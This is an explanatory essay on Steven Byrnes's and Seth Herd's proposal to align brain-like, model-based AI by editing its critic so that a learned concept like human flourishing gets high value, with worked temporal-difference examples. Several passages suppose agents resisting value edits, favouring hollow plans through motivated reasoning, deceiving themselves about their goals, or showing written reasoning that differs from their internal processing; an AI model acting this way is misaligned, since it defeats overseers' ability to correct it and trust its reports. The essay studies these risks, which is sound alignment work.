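# Giving a learned concept high value in brain-like, model-based AI agents

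## How a model-based agent with an explicit value function works

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can evaluate a plan before acting on it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done about as broadly as people can, will eventually work this way and will learn and plan similarly to the human brain.

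A model-based agent with an explicit value function would contain a learned component that assigns a value to each plan the agent considers. Byrnes and Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, propose using this component to align the agent, that is, to make it want what its designers intend. They would pick a concept the agent has already learned, such as human flourishing, and give it a high value. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has a related idea for networks that weren't built with a planner but may have developed one during training. Much of the argument about these proposals is about what a value function does inside an agent and where its values come from.

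### A robot with two rooms to choose from

A robot stands in a corridor with a door on each side. The left door leads to a workshop with a charging dock, and the right door leads to a storeroom with a weaker dock. The robot uses four parts to learn where to go.

The robot's *world model* predicts what happens next. For example, it predicts that the left door leads to the workshop and that rolling there uses some battery. The *actor*, or policy, proposes moves such as "go left". The *critic*, or value function, estimates how much reward will follow from being in a given place. The *reward function* scores what actually happens. It is a few lines of code that subtract 1 for every move into a room, add 10 when the robot plugs in at the workshop, and add 4 when it plugs in at the storeroom.

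The engineers write the reward function by hand. The robot learns the other three parts from experience, and in a capable agent these would be large neural networks.

### How the critic learns

The quantity that the critic tries to estimate is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, if the robot goes from the corridor to the workshop and plugs in, it collects −1 and then 10, so its return from the corridor is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If it goes to the storeroom and plugs in there instead, its return is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6.

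The robot could wait until the end of each trip and compare the critic's estimate with the return it really got. For long tasks that is slow. Temporal-difference learning updates the critic after every step instead, by comparing one estimate with the next. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has arrived in, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's current estimates for the two states. The first two terms make up a fresher estimate of what s was worth, since they include one piece of reward that really arrived. The critic then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one: V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

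Suppose every value starts at 0 and α = 0.5. On the first trip the robot rolls into the workshop at a cost of 1, and V(corridor) drops to −0.5. It plugs in, receives 10, and the trip ends, so V(workshop) rises to 5. On the second trip it rolls from the corridor into the workshop again, and this time

δ = −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4

which lifts V(corridor) from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5. The only reward on that move was the −1. The corridor gained value anyway, because it led to a place that the critic already rated highly. If the robot keeps going left, V(workshop) settles at 10 and V(corridor) at 8, which are the true returns.

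In this textbook form, value moves backward only one step per trip, which seems unable to explain how people can plan a holiday a month ahead without having rehearsed it millions of times. Byrnes answers that the brain attaches value to concepts that stay active for a long time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so a single lunch may be enough to change the thought's value.

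### Reward and value

Now suppose that someone cuts the power to the workshop dock overnight, so the reward function gives no reward for plugging in there. The critic still values the workshop at 10, so a robot that plans with its critic will go left. It finds that the dock has no power, and the workshop's value falls to 5. Going left still scores −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which is more than the storeroom's 2.6, so the robot goes left again. The storeroom scores higher only after this second trip, when the workshop's value falls to 2.5.

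The agent learns from reward and uses value to choose its actions. The two agree when the agent has had plenty of experience and its environment has not changed, but otherwise they can differ greatly. A planning agent pursues whatever its critic currently rates highly, even if the reward function would give no reward for it.

Alignment researchers distinguish between outer and inner alignment, either of which can fail. Outer alignment means that the reward function matches what the designers want. It fails if a robot is rewarded for charging when its owners wanted parcels delivered. Inner alignment means that the goals the agent has learned match the reward function. A robot that keeps visiting a dead charging dock is a mild failure of inner alignment.

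### A critic can train the actor, or judge plans, or both

In some agents the critic works only during training. The actor has a learned tendency to turn left or right. A positive temporal-difference error strengthens the tendency behind the last move, and a negative one weakens it. The actor alone picks each move, so the engineers could delete the critic after training and the robot would behave as before.

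Other agents also use the critic when choosing an action. The actor proposes "left", the world model predicts a trip to the workshop, and the critic scores that outcome. The same happens for "right", and the agent takes the action with the better score.

The difference matters if an engineer sets V(workshop) to 0 in the trained robot. A robot of the first kind turns left as before, though if it is still learning, the new value may eventually change its habits. A planning robot computes −1 for the left door and 2.6 for the right, so it turns right on its next decision. Editing a concept's value to change behaviour, as Byrnes and Herd suggest, therefore has its most direct effect on an agent whose critic evaluates plans.

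### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes thinks the human brain is this kind of plan-judging agent. He describes the whole mechanism in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, part of a fifteen-post series first published in 2022. He presents it as his current belief and does not claim that neuroscientists agree on it. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, he likened the safety-relevant part of brain-like AGI to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning "with a multi-dimensional value function". The robot's parts correspond roughly to the parts of the brain in his account, as follows.

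| Part | In the robot | In Byrnes's model | Where he places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Which door leads where | One side of the "Thought Generator" | Mainly cortex |
| Actor | Proposals to go left or right | The other side of the "Thought Generator" | Mainly cortex |
| Critic | A number for each place | The "Thought Assessor" that predicts valence | Striatum |
| Reward function | A few lines of code | Innate circuits of the "Steering Subsystem" | Hypothalamus and brainstem |

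The first three rows belong to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits come more or less directly from the genome. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which form to attach for which state. It holds similar rules for a body, such as which muscles to contract in order to vomit, when to raise goosebumps, and what to do when food runs short. It also sends out reward, which Byrnes thinks is most of the reason a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel things and a human's learns human things. His example, which he admits is crude, is that the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the human's rewards social standing.

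The thought of debt motivates people, which is hard to explain under this arrangement because the Steering Subsystem has no access to learned concepts. Each person's cortex learns concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce during their life. The genome cannot have wired an innate circuit to the neurons that represent these concepts, because nobody could know in advance what those neurons would come to mean.

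Byrnes's solution is a set of Thought Assessors, small learned predictors that each take in activity from all over the Thought Generator and learn from experience to predict one Steering Subsystem signal shortly before it comes. He guesses there are hundreds or thousands. One might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another crying. Suppose a pattern of activity in the cortex encodes kittens shivering in cold rain. The crying assessor has no label for the pattern, but it has learned that tears tend to follow it. From then on, the same neurons that let the person reason about what will happen to the kittens also bring on tears when the person merely imagines the scene.

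To make a decision, the Thought Generator first settles on a thought, such as "I'm going to eat candy right now". The assessors turn the thought into what Byrnes calls a scorecard, a fixed list of predictions that hardwired circuits can use. Those circuits combine the scorecard with direct information about things like pain and hunger to evaluate the thought as a whole. Byrnes calls the result valence. If valence is high, the thought strengthens and persists, and it can start to move muscles and call up further thoughts. If valence is very low, another thought replaces it. Over a lifetime, valence also trains the Thought Generator, which is the actor in this system, to produce better thoughts.

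Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary fish swimming home to its cave. It reaches a fork in the kelp, where a right turn leads to a reef with food, and the thought of the reef briefly replaces the thought of the cave. The fish turns right if the thought of the reef has a higher valence. Otherwise it drops the thought and swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. Byrnes argues that such thoughts have to occur one at a time because they use largely the same neurons across the cortex. He cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007) of rats at a fork in a maze, whose hippocampal neurons represented the two routes one after the other.

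The critic, an assessor in the striatum, predicts valence, and the Steering Subsystem usually adopts that prediction but can override it. For example, an animal badly short of salt may have learned that a certain cue means something nasty and salty is coming, so the critic predicts negative valence. But a separate assessor predicts the taste of salt, innate circuits detect the deficiency, and the Steering Subsystem assigns positive valence instead. This is one of several ways in which Byrnes's model differs from textbook reinforcement learning. Another is that reward in the brain depends partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas in the textbooks it depends only on states and actions.

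In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher sympathetic to Byrnes calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks a proper test would require very large new brain-mapping projects. The essay does include some encouraging evidence from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends its signals to a different compartment of the structure where the fly learns associations. We would expect this if a brain trains many separate predictors with many separate signals, but it falls far short of showing that humans have an assessor for crying.

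### Does the cortex start from nothing?

This account assumes that the Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch". Byrnes defines the phrase in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights and a blank flash drive are other examples. In his view, the genome still supplies the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, but none of its learned content.

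Byrnes says most neuroscientists have never framed the question in these terms. He calls his survey of opinion a caricature, and it consists largely of guesses about what people would say. He counts Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, among those in favour, along with probably many others in the same "connectionist" tradition. He expects Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who talk of an old brain and a new one, to agree. The closest match he has found in print is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) by George Ellis and Mark Solms.

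Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, reject the hypothesis. They hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model cognition with probabilistic programs would probably reject it too. So do people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", who think the cortex is a learning machine that starts out with useful behaviour already in it. Two well-known 2019 papers, one by Tony Zador and one by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, discuss what is innate in the brain as a whole. Byrnes reads both as overlooking the possibility that the cortex and the brainstem differ completely in what is innate.

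The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not yet control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. If that is right, whatever a newborn does well must come from elsewhere in the brain. But infant studies are hard to interpret. Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and a three-month-old has already had some four million waking seconds to learn. Byrnes also points to the 50 billion granule cells of the cerebellum. Their fine wiring looks random, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify it, so any later stage that uses their output would have to learn how. His own confidence rests mostly on having assumed the hypothesis for years and repeatedly found good explanations with it, which may be a fair reason for him but is hard for other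 people to check.

Chen and Macosko (2026) apply the same division to brain cell types in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not yet passed peer review. New cell atlases of the mouse brain show, surprisingly, that neurons are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum, which have far more neurons, repeat a fairly small set of types. Chen and Macosko propose that a "learning subsystem" grows by copying standard modules and a "steering subsystem" by adding specialized cell types, one for each innate job. They take both terms and a comparison with business software from Byrnes, so their proposal can hardly be called an independent discovery of the split. The cell counts are still evidence that the two regions evolved differently. They fit a cortex that learns from scratch, but they would also fit one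 that begins life with some useful content stored in the connections between ordinary cells.

This dispute has limited bearing on AI design. Engineers normally start a neural network from random weights, so an artificial world model would learn from scratch even if the cortex does not. The agent's knowledge would then end up in huge, unlabeled data structures. If designers want the agent to care about curing Alzheimer's disease, that concept could be anywhere in those structures, and early in training it may not exist yet. Byrnes notes that the same problem applies to evolution. Attaching high valence to the idea of having many descendants would have been useful, but nothing in the genome could indicate which neurons would come to represent that idea.

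### Will anyone build such an agent?

Brain-like AGI does not exist. Researchers have built many model-based agents with critics, mainly for games and robotics, but none comes close to the general competence Byrnes has in mind. Experiments on current systems therefore provide only indirect evidence about his and Herd's plan.

It is also uncertain whether AI will go this way. Byrnes expects large language models to level off before they reach general intelligence. In 2026 he still thinks current models fall absurdly short of being able, for example, to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. He is much less definite about when the alternative might arrive, and says that understanding the learning parts of the brain well enough to build their equivalent could take 5 years, or 20, or 100.

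Many AI researchers disagree with Byrnes about language models. As Asterisk describes their view, a large enough model might store so much knowledge that it need not keep learning, and might predict well enough without a separate world model. Asterisk concedes that, if so, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The progress of language-model agents by 2026 is some evidence for this view, but Byrnes's test is a project lasting years, and good results on shorter tasks do not show how close the models are to passing it.

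The post *Steering subsystems* argues that developers may find it "irresistible" to add a steering component to a language model that is not much of an agent by itself, because doing so could bring rapid gains in capability. The post regards this as dangerous, but argues that a steering component should be somewhat easier to align than the whole system it steers. Some of the reasoning about brain-like agents would then also apply to systems whose knowledge came from predicting text, if the added component determines which plans the system pursues.

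## The plan of Byrnes and Herd: make the agent value a concept it has learned

In 2023, Byrnes published the plan he would try if someone announced a working algorithm for brain-like AGI tomorrow and there were no time to find a better one. He calls it mediocre. He has no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it wouldn't, and by "work" he means only that the future turns out much better than the present. He is still more hopeful than Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who, as Byrnes understands him, thinks it at least 90% likely that developers would get nowhere near the goal they intended.

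### Learning to love the moon

Byrnes begins by imagining a teenager whose life changes when her greatest hero tells her that the moon is the best thing there is. Without being taught each behavior separately, she starts gazing at the moon at night, collects moon-themed trading cards, and signs up when NASA asks for volunteers to fly there. She would also try to stop a supervillain who threatened to blow up the moon.

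In Byrnes's account, the hero changed her value function in one place, so that thoughts involving the moon now have high valence. The trading cards, the flight and the night sky all involve the moon. Byrnes explains in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* that he means something closer to "motivational" than to "hedonic" valence, so the change affects what she pursues, whether or not she enjoys it.

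Byrnes thinks people assign value to bare concepts, such as the moon, even though the moon is neither a plan someone can carry out nor a future someone can bring about. He thinks the ability to do so is built into the brain's learning algorithm. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he describes the value of a concept as a learned rule of thumb. For the moon lover, the rule is that the more a plan or an imagined future involves the moon, the more likely it is to be worth pursuing.

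Byrnes agrees that a clever moon lover might notice that this makes no sense, but he doubts that noticing would stop her from loving the moon. Reflecting on one's life is also a series of thoughts, each with its own valence, and the reasons have to stop somewhere. Most listeners already care if someone says that a policy will bring justice to the oppressed, but they feel no pull if someone says that trousers need an even number of belt loops because otherwise the number would be odd. A moon lover who reflects will weigh the moon against friendship, food and everything else she values, and if the moon's valence is high enough, it will shape her conclusions.

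### From the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes proposes that designers do to an AGI what the hero did to the teenager. He uses human flourishing as an example target, but treats the choice of target as an open question. The plan has five steps.

1. The designers train the agent as if they cared only about its capabilities, until it has the concept. An agent that has taken in a great deal of human language will have some concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to understand people who use the phrase.
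2. They find the activations in the world model that represent the concept, for example by recording which units become active when a character in a video says the words, and then check the result with other tools.
3. They edit the value function so that these activations produce a very high value.
4. They lower the value of everything else, either to zero at once or by letting it decay.
5. They let the agent run.

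The first step requires the agent to learn the concept before it becomes able and willing to resist the edit, and Byrnes can only hope that this happens.

In Herd's more concrete description of the third step, the designers ask the agent to think about human flourishing, freeze the system while it is doing so, and strengthen the connections from the active units in the world model to the critic. In the comments on *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, he imagines surgeons doing the same to a person. They ask the patient to think about doing whatever the surgeons say, and they record the patient's brain state. While the patient sleeps, they confirm as well as they can that they recorded the right thought, bring the same state back, and strengthen the synapses from the neurons active in that state to the dopamine system. The patient wakes up loving the idea of doing what the surgeons say.

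Byrnes does not claim to know what the edited agent would do, but he finds it at least plausible that it would do things he would call good or even great. The agent's concept of human flourishing would be a loose bundle of associations, and the agent would judge every plan, including plans for thinking about its own goals, by how well the plan activated that bundle.

### Adding up the value of a thought

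To explain why valuing a concept would change an agent's plans, Byrnes uses a simple model. A thought is made of pieces, and the value of the thought is a weighted average of the values of the pieces:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v₁ is the value of the first piece and w₁ is its weight, which depends on how prominent that piece is in the thought. The weights add up to 1. Byrnes gives no numbers, so the ones below only illustrate the arithmetic.

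Suppose the moon lover values the moon at 10, posters at 1 and white circles at 0, and she imagines a moon poster on her wall. If the weights in her thought are 0.5 for the moon, 0.3 for the poster and 0.2 for the white circle, the thought scores 5 + 0.3 + 0 = 5.3. If she thinks mainly about the poster, and the weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it scores 1.7. Byrnes thinks people's valuations shift with their attention like this all the time. The same trip to the gym is attractive when someone thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution and unattractive when they think of it as an hour in a loud, cold room.

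Suppose the edit has set the value of human flourishing to 10 and everything else to 0. The thought "recharge the battery" then scores 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer recharging to standing still. But the agent can also think "recharge the battery, so that I can go on helping people flourish". If the battery has a weight of 0.6 in this thought and flourishing has a weight of 0.4, the thought scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the agent goes to the charger.

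Byrnes says that an omniscient agent could derive the appeal of each step from the goal. A real agent would probably be incompetent if it had to connect every small chore to human flourishing before doing it. It needs to store value on the chores themselves, and the temporal-difference rule from the robot example does this. Suppose recharging regularly leads straight to a thought whose value the designers hold fixed at 10. With no reward, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the value of recharging rises from 0 to 4.5 after the first time and 6.75 after the second, and approaches 9 with repetition. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the agent's old values fade gradually while this process gives value to whatever serves the new goal.

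This makes the agent competent, but it also makes the agent value recharging for its own sake. Nothing in the code marks flourishing as the end and recharging as the means, so the agent might reflect on its life and choose recharging over flourishing. Byrnes admits that this could happen. He hopes that a useful step always ends up with less value than the thing it is useful for, so that flourishing stays far above the rest. In the calculation, the step does end up with less value, but only slightly, at 9 against 10. A step five links away from the goal would settle at about 5.9. The margin depends on the discount factor and on how directly each habit leads to flourishing.

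### When the valued thing is under threat

The additive model can give a positive score to the destruction of something the agent values. For example, the thought "a supervillain blows up the moon" contains the moon. If the moon has a positive weight and everything else in the thought is worth 0, the thought gets a positive score, so an agent that loves the moon should welcome the explosion.

In 2023 Byrnes suggested that a person imagines an event such as the loss of the moon in two steps, first with the moon present and then with it gone. The change from good to nothing would feel bad because of something related to the temporal-difference error. With a value of 10 before, 0 after, no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. If the person instead imagines that the moon seems lost and then turns out to be safe, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Byrnes left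 out the details and said he was still a bit unsure of them.

He rewrote his explanation of such cases in June 2026, in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. He now claims only that the critic's learned guess is roughly additive. Innate drives can override that guess, as they do in the salt-starved animal, which is how someone can hate an enemy and still enjoy imagining the enemy's defeat. He doubts that other cases need explaining. For example, a driver who looks forward to avoiding traffic is probably picturing a clear road, which is pleasant in itself. He is still unsure of the details. When readers doubted the additive claim, he replied that he had not tried to justify it there, and that it might be enough for his purposes if valence is roughly additive in some circumstances.

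The revision makes the plan harder to assess. If people dread losing what they love partly because of innate drives, an artificial agent without those drives may not dread such a loss. It may give the thought of a dead planet a value near 0 because the thought doesn't include flourishing. It would still prefer a plan that scores 4. But without a strong aversion to destroying human beings, it would have to compare plans correctly to protect them, and a plan to destroy them could still score well if it kept the idea of flourishing active.

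### Plans that only sound right

The same weakness shows up with slogans. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the thought "demolish the hospital, and then people will flourish" scores 4, the same as recharging the battery in order to help people. The sum has no term for whether the second half of the thought follows from the first.

Byrnes answers that perception and belief constrain what an agent can think. His example in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* is a person who wants to open a coconut. She keeps "and then the coconut will be open" in mind and searches for a beginning that makes the whole story plausible. Singing to the coconut doesn't work as a beginning because her world model predicts that the coconut would stay shut. The world model learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors, so it doesn't drift towards whatever would be rewarding. For example, people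 don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash.

With this addition, the hospital plan fails. The agent's world model predicts untreated patients, and the thought of flourishing people doesn't fit that prediction, so the plan loses the part that gave it value. The critic supplies only the preference, so this check depends on the world model's predictions being accurate.

Byrnes also describes a way around this safeguard. An agent can't choose its beliefs directly, but it can choose what to look at, and its beliefs follow from what it sees. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the first fifty. If he avoids thinking about what he is doing, his world model will update toward that belief.

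A similar bias affects planning. A person working out how something good might happen keeps going because the thought of the good outcome adds value to every step of the search. Working out how her plan might fail is unpleasant at every step, because she is thinking about failure, so she stops at the first excuse. For this reason, companies often have a separate "red team" look for flaws in a design. An agent that places a very high value on human flourishing would presumably find it easier to think about hopeful plans than about objections to them.

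The same problem appears when people talk about their goals. Someone who announces that he will quit smoking is thinking mostly about how the announcement sounds and what sort of person it makes him. The effort of quitting is further off and has less influence on whether he makes the announcement. Byrnes thinks that people can therefore be entirely sincere about values that have little effect on their behaviour. In the additive model, an agent might likewise score giving a speech about human flourishing at 7, because the thought is mostly about that concept, and spending a week arranging vaccine deliveries at 2.

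Byrnes expects future AI to be prone to motivated reasoning, although he thinks it may not matter very much. People are seldom biased about whether they packed an umbrella, since they get wet if they are wrong. They are far more biased about politics, where being wrong usually has no consequences for them. Judging whether a plan will help humanity flourish over several decades seems more like politics. An agent would get plenty of correction on how batteries work but much less on whether its idea of a good society was sound.

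### Editing the value or changing the reward

The plan described so far changes the agent's value function once and leaves its reward function alone. Byrnes has also sketched a version that changes the reward function. People label videos second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when someone says the words "human flourishing". The labels train a new thought assessor, one of the small predictors described in the previous section, to respond when the agent's thoughts involve human flourishing. The designers then freeze the assessor, deploy the agent, and reward it in proportion to how strongly each thought activates the assessor.

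Byrnes calls this a lousy method, but thinks that with a good deal more thought it has a more than zero chance of working. One reader objected that once the agent had become more intelligent, the designers would have no way to tell whether the assessor was generalizing wrongly, and Byrnes agreed.

The two versions behave very differently if the agent goes on learning. Suppose the designers edit the value of a state in which people flourish to 10, while the reward function from the agent's earlier training is still running and gives 0 for that state. The episode ends after the state, so there is no later value to count, and the temporal-difference error is simply the reward minus the current value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit changes the value to

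10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9

and every further visit removes another tenth of what is left. After n visits the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ:

| Visits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The agent unlearns its goal when it achieves it. If the reward function also gives 10 for the state, as it might in the version with the assessor, the error is 10 − 10 = 0 and the value does not change. But then the agent's learning pushes it towards any thought that activates the assessor, whether or not people are flourishing.

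A one-time edit to a value lasts longer in Byrnes's model of the brain than under the textbook rule. Under the textbook rule, a reward of 0 at the end of an episode means that the state was worth nothing. In Byrnes's model, a guess that no innate drive overrides becomes the actual valence, so a guess of 10 produces a valence of 10 and leaves no error to learn from. The value falls only when an innate circuit overrides the guess. If that happened on two visits out of ten, with a valence of 0 each time, the value would fall from 10 to 8.1, compared with 3.5 for the textbook agent.

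The designers have to decide what happens to the old reward function. Byrnes says he set up his example so that almost nothing changes the agent's desires after the one edit, which suggests removing or silencing the old rewards. But the designers can't switch off learning in the critic, because the agent still has to learn to value recharging and other useful steps. They could hold the value of flourishing fixed and let all other values change. That is easy when the critic is a table with one number for each state, but harder when it is a neural network, where the same weights contribute to many values.

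Learning can weaken the edit even without any reward. Byrnes notes that when a person keeps switching between two thoughts, their values move closer together. If she alternates between thinking of her New Year's resolution and of the cold, noisy gym, the gym becomes a little less unpleasant and the resolution a little less inspiring. Similarly, if an agent constantly switches between the thought of human flourishing and a list of chores, the chores might gradually become more attractive and human flourishing less so.

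### Would the agent deceive itself?

Byrnes thinks an agent that loves human flourishing wouldn't edit its own beliefs so that it thinks everyone is flourishing, or that flourishing is another word for hydrogen, though this might seem easier than helping people flourish. Similarly, the moon lover doesn't respond to the supervillain by taping a white paper circle to the ceiling and brainwashing herself into believing that it is the moon.

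He argues that editing one's own beliefs is complicated, so an agent would do it on purpose, as part of a plan. A plan is a thought, and the agent scores it with its current values and beliefs. The moon lover currently knows that the paper circle isn't the moon, so when she imagines the outcome of the plan, she sees a destroyed moon and a deluded version of herself, and she doesn't want that. Her future self's satisfaction doesn't count in the plan's favour unless she already values satisfaction.

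The argument assumes that the agent highly values flourishing in the world, and that it distinguishes this from its own belief that people are flourishing. A critic that responded to any thought containing the idea of flourishing could give a good score to "I will believe that everyone is flourishing". The agent therefore needs the same help from its world model as it did with the hospital plan.

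A reader commenting on Byrnes's plan objected that people constantly fool themselves in this way without planning to. He argued that people can't value something they can't represent. If a person's only idea of the moon is a white disc overhead, she wants to protect a white disc, and a paper one would satisfy her. He gave the example of bodybuilders who inject an oil called synthol, which makes their arms bulge without making them strong. Other people say they value peace and harmony, but avoid every argument until their conflicts can no longer be solved.

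He added that an agent with shallow values can resist better ones, because it judges any change by the values it already has. If the owner of the paper moon is told about the real one, she is being asked to give up something she can easily protect for a rock far beyond her reach. By her present values the paper counts as a moon, so the trade looks bad to her. The mechanism that Byrnes relies on to keep good values from degenerating would then also keep poor values from improving.

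Byrnes replied that the objection conflates several different failures. The designers might attach value to the wrong concept. The agent might give in to short-term desires that conflict with its long-term ones. Or it might have good long-term desires but pursue them badly through ignorance or confusion. He accepted that an agent built to his plan could fail in any of these ways. But he wouldn't say that someone who wants enormous arms and injects synthol has made a mistake about his own goal, since enormous arms may be what he wants. Byrnes also insisted that a person can care about something she will never perceive, such as the well-being of creatures too far away for any signal to reach her.

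The two also disagreed about how values improve. The commenter pointed out that a child who eats too many sweets and feels sick comes to want better food, as if the desire for sweets had been serving the child's health all along. Byrnes explained that the child really did want sweets, and that the child's values changed when the brainstem sent negative reward. An AGI that received a single edit would have no such circuit to correct it. Byrnes would also rather get the agent's current desires right than rely on later improvement, because an agent that wants to wipe out humanity today could release a plague tomorrow, before its values improve.

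The commenter was less worried about that case. He expected that an agent strong enough to destroy humanity would first have sorted out its conflicting desires, and would be careful with anything it might value later. He also expected any attempt to lock in good values to fail.

Byrnes has a good answer to deliberate self-deception but a weaker one to shallow values. He explains why an agent that understands the difference between real and imagined flourishing would prefer real flourishing, but he doesn't show that the agent's concept of flourishing will be deep enough to include that difference. The plan also removes the rewards that might correct a shallow concept later, so it depends heavily on the concept the designers find in the second step.

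### Herd's case for selecting a goal

Herd is more enthusiastic about the plan than Byrnes. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, he places it in a wider family of proposals. In these, a system learns about the world by any method that works, and one of the things it has learned is then chosen as its goal. The usual alternative is to reward good behaviour and hope that the right goal forms.

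He compares the two approaches to teaching an alien the meaning of kindness without a shared language. The teacher could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but the alien might conclude that the examples were about charity and that charity was slightly contemptible. If the teacher could read the alien's mind, she could wait until it was thinking about something like kindness and say "that!" If the alien knew some of her language, she could also use the word. Rewarding an AI for good behaviour is like relying on the examples alone. Any set of examples fits many goals, and the AI may learn one that leads it to act differently from what was intended in a new situation.

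Selecting a goal also makes use of predictive learning. A system that predicts the next frame of a video can compare its prediction with the real frame in thousands of places and learn from every error, while a reward is one number. It also needs no labels, because the data supply the right answer. Herd therefore expects predictive learning to produce richer concepts than reinforcement does. When a reader asked for evidence, he said he knew of no rigorous comparison and had no good reference. He was relying on the common opinion that language models, which learn mostly by prediction, had overtaken the game-playing systems that learned by reinforcement. This is a reasonable argument about where an agent's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that a concept that is good for prediction is also a good goal. Herd acknowledges that even a well-learned concept could differ from ours or fail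 in unfamiliar circumstances.

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, effort or lost performance that a safer system requires. Herd thinks the plan also has the advantage of a small alignment tax, because designers could start with an agent they wanted to build anyway and adjust the part that already steers it. Developers under pressure to compete would be more likely to adopt such a method than one that required a new kind of AI.

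Herd also claims that selecting a goal eliminates the inner alignment problem. This is partly true, because the designers no longer rely on reward to create the goal. But the decay calculation shows that the problem can return. If the agent keeps learning from a reward function that conflicts with the edit, its values will move away from the chosen goal.

In 2023 he wrote that even if plans like this one were as promising as he believed, he would still put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. He also said he had found no commentary arguing that they wouldn't work, but this was weak evidence in their favour because, as he complained in the same place, hardly anyone had paid attention to them. He worried that a promising but untested plan could give developers an excuse to move faster.

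### How different is this from ordinary training?

One reader compared Herd's approach to raising children, since parents also teach by explaining what is good and bad. Herd thought the two differed in an important way. A parent can tell a child that hitting people is wrong, but the child decides how much to care, and may care only out of attachment to the parent. To match the plan, the parent would have to say "hitting is bad" and at the same moment rewire the child's brain so that the thought of hitting predicted something terrible. Herd calls what parents do "goal suggestion".

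Another reader raised a harder question about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and developers use the comparisons to train the model further. Some researchers think this mostly brings out behaviour the model had already learned from predicting text. If so, the reader said, RLHF also selects goals from learned knowledge.

Herd agreed. He added that even if those researchers are wrong, RLHF could count as selecting a goal from what the model knows, though the goal would be poorly specified and possibly dangerous, something like "do things people like in these contexts". He thought "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for his own approach. On this view, his approach differs from reinforcement in degree, since the model's existing concepts limit which goals it can acquire in both cases. Herd's designers choose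 a concept they have examined, while RLHF leaves the training process to find some concept that fits people's ratings.

Herd puts more hope in a version of the idea for agents built around language models. Such an agent repeatedly prompts a language model to make plans, take actions and consider the results. Its designers can write its goal in plain English. His example is an agent told to pursue human flourishing first and to make its owner a lot of money second. The designers don't need to search for the concept, because what the model has learned about the words is enough to identify it. People and other copies of the model can read the agent's written reasoning and review its plans.

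However, writing a goal into a prompt is less direct than editing a critic. The language model has to interpret the sentence and give it priority over other tendencies it acquired in training, and no single number sets the goal's weight. Herd also warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect its internal processing, and that a model playing a helpful character may slip into playing a hostile one. He suggests having many independent copies check each plan, so that the other copies would outvote a rare hostile answer.

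### Do powerful agents have critics?

The original plan edits the agent's critic, so the agent must have one. Herd wrote in 2023 that every powerful reinforcement learner he knew of did. His example was AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and uses its critic, a learned estimate of how good each position is, to decide which line of play is best. The critic is therefore used to evaluate plans, as Byrnes's proposal requires.

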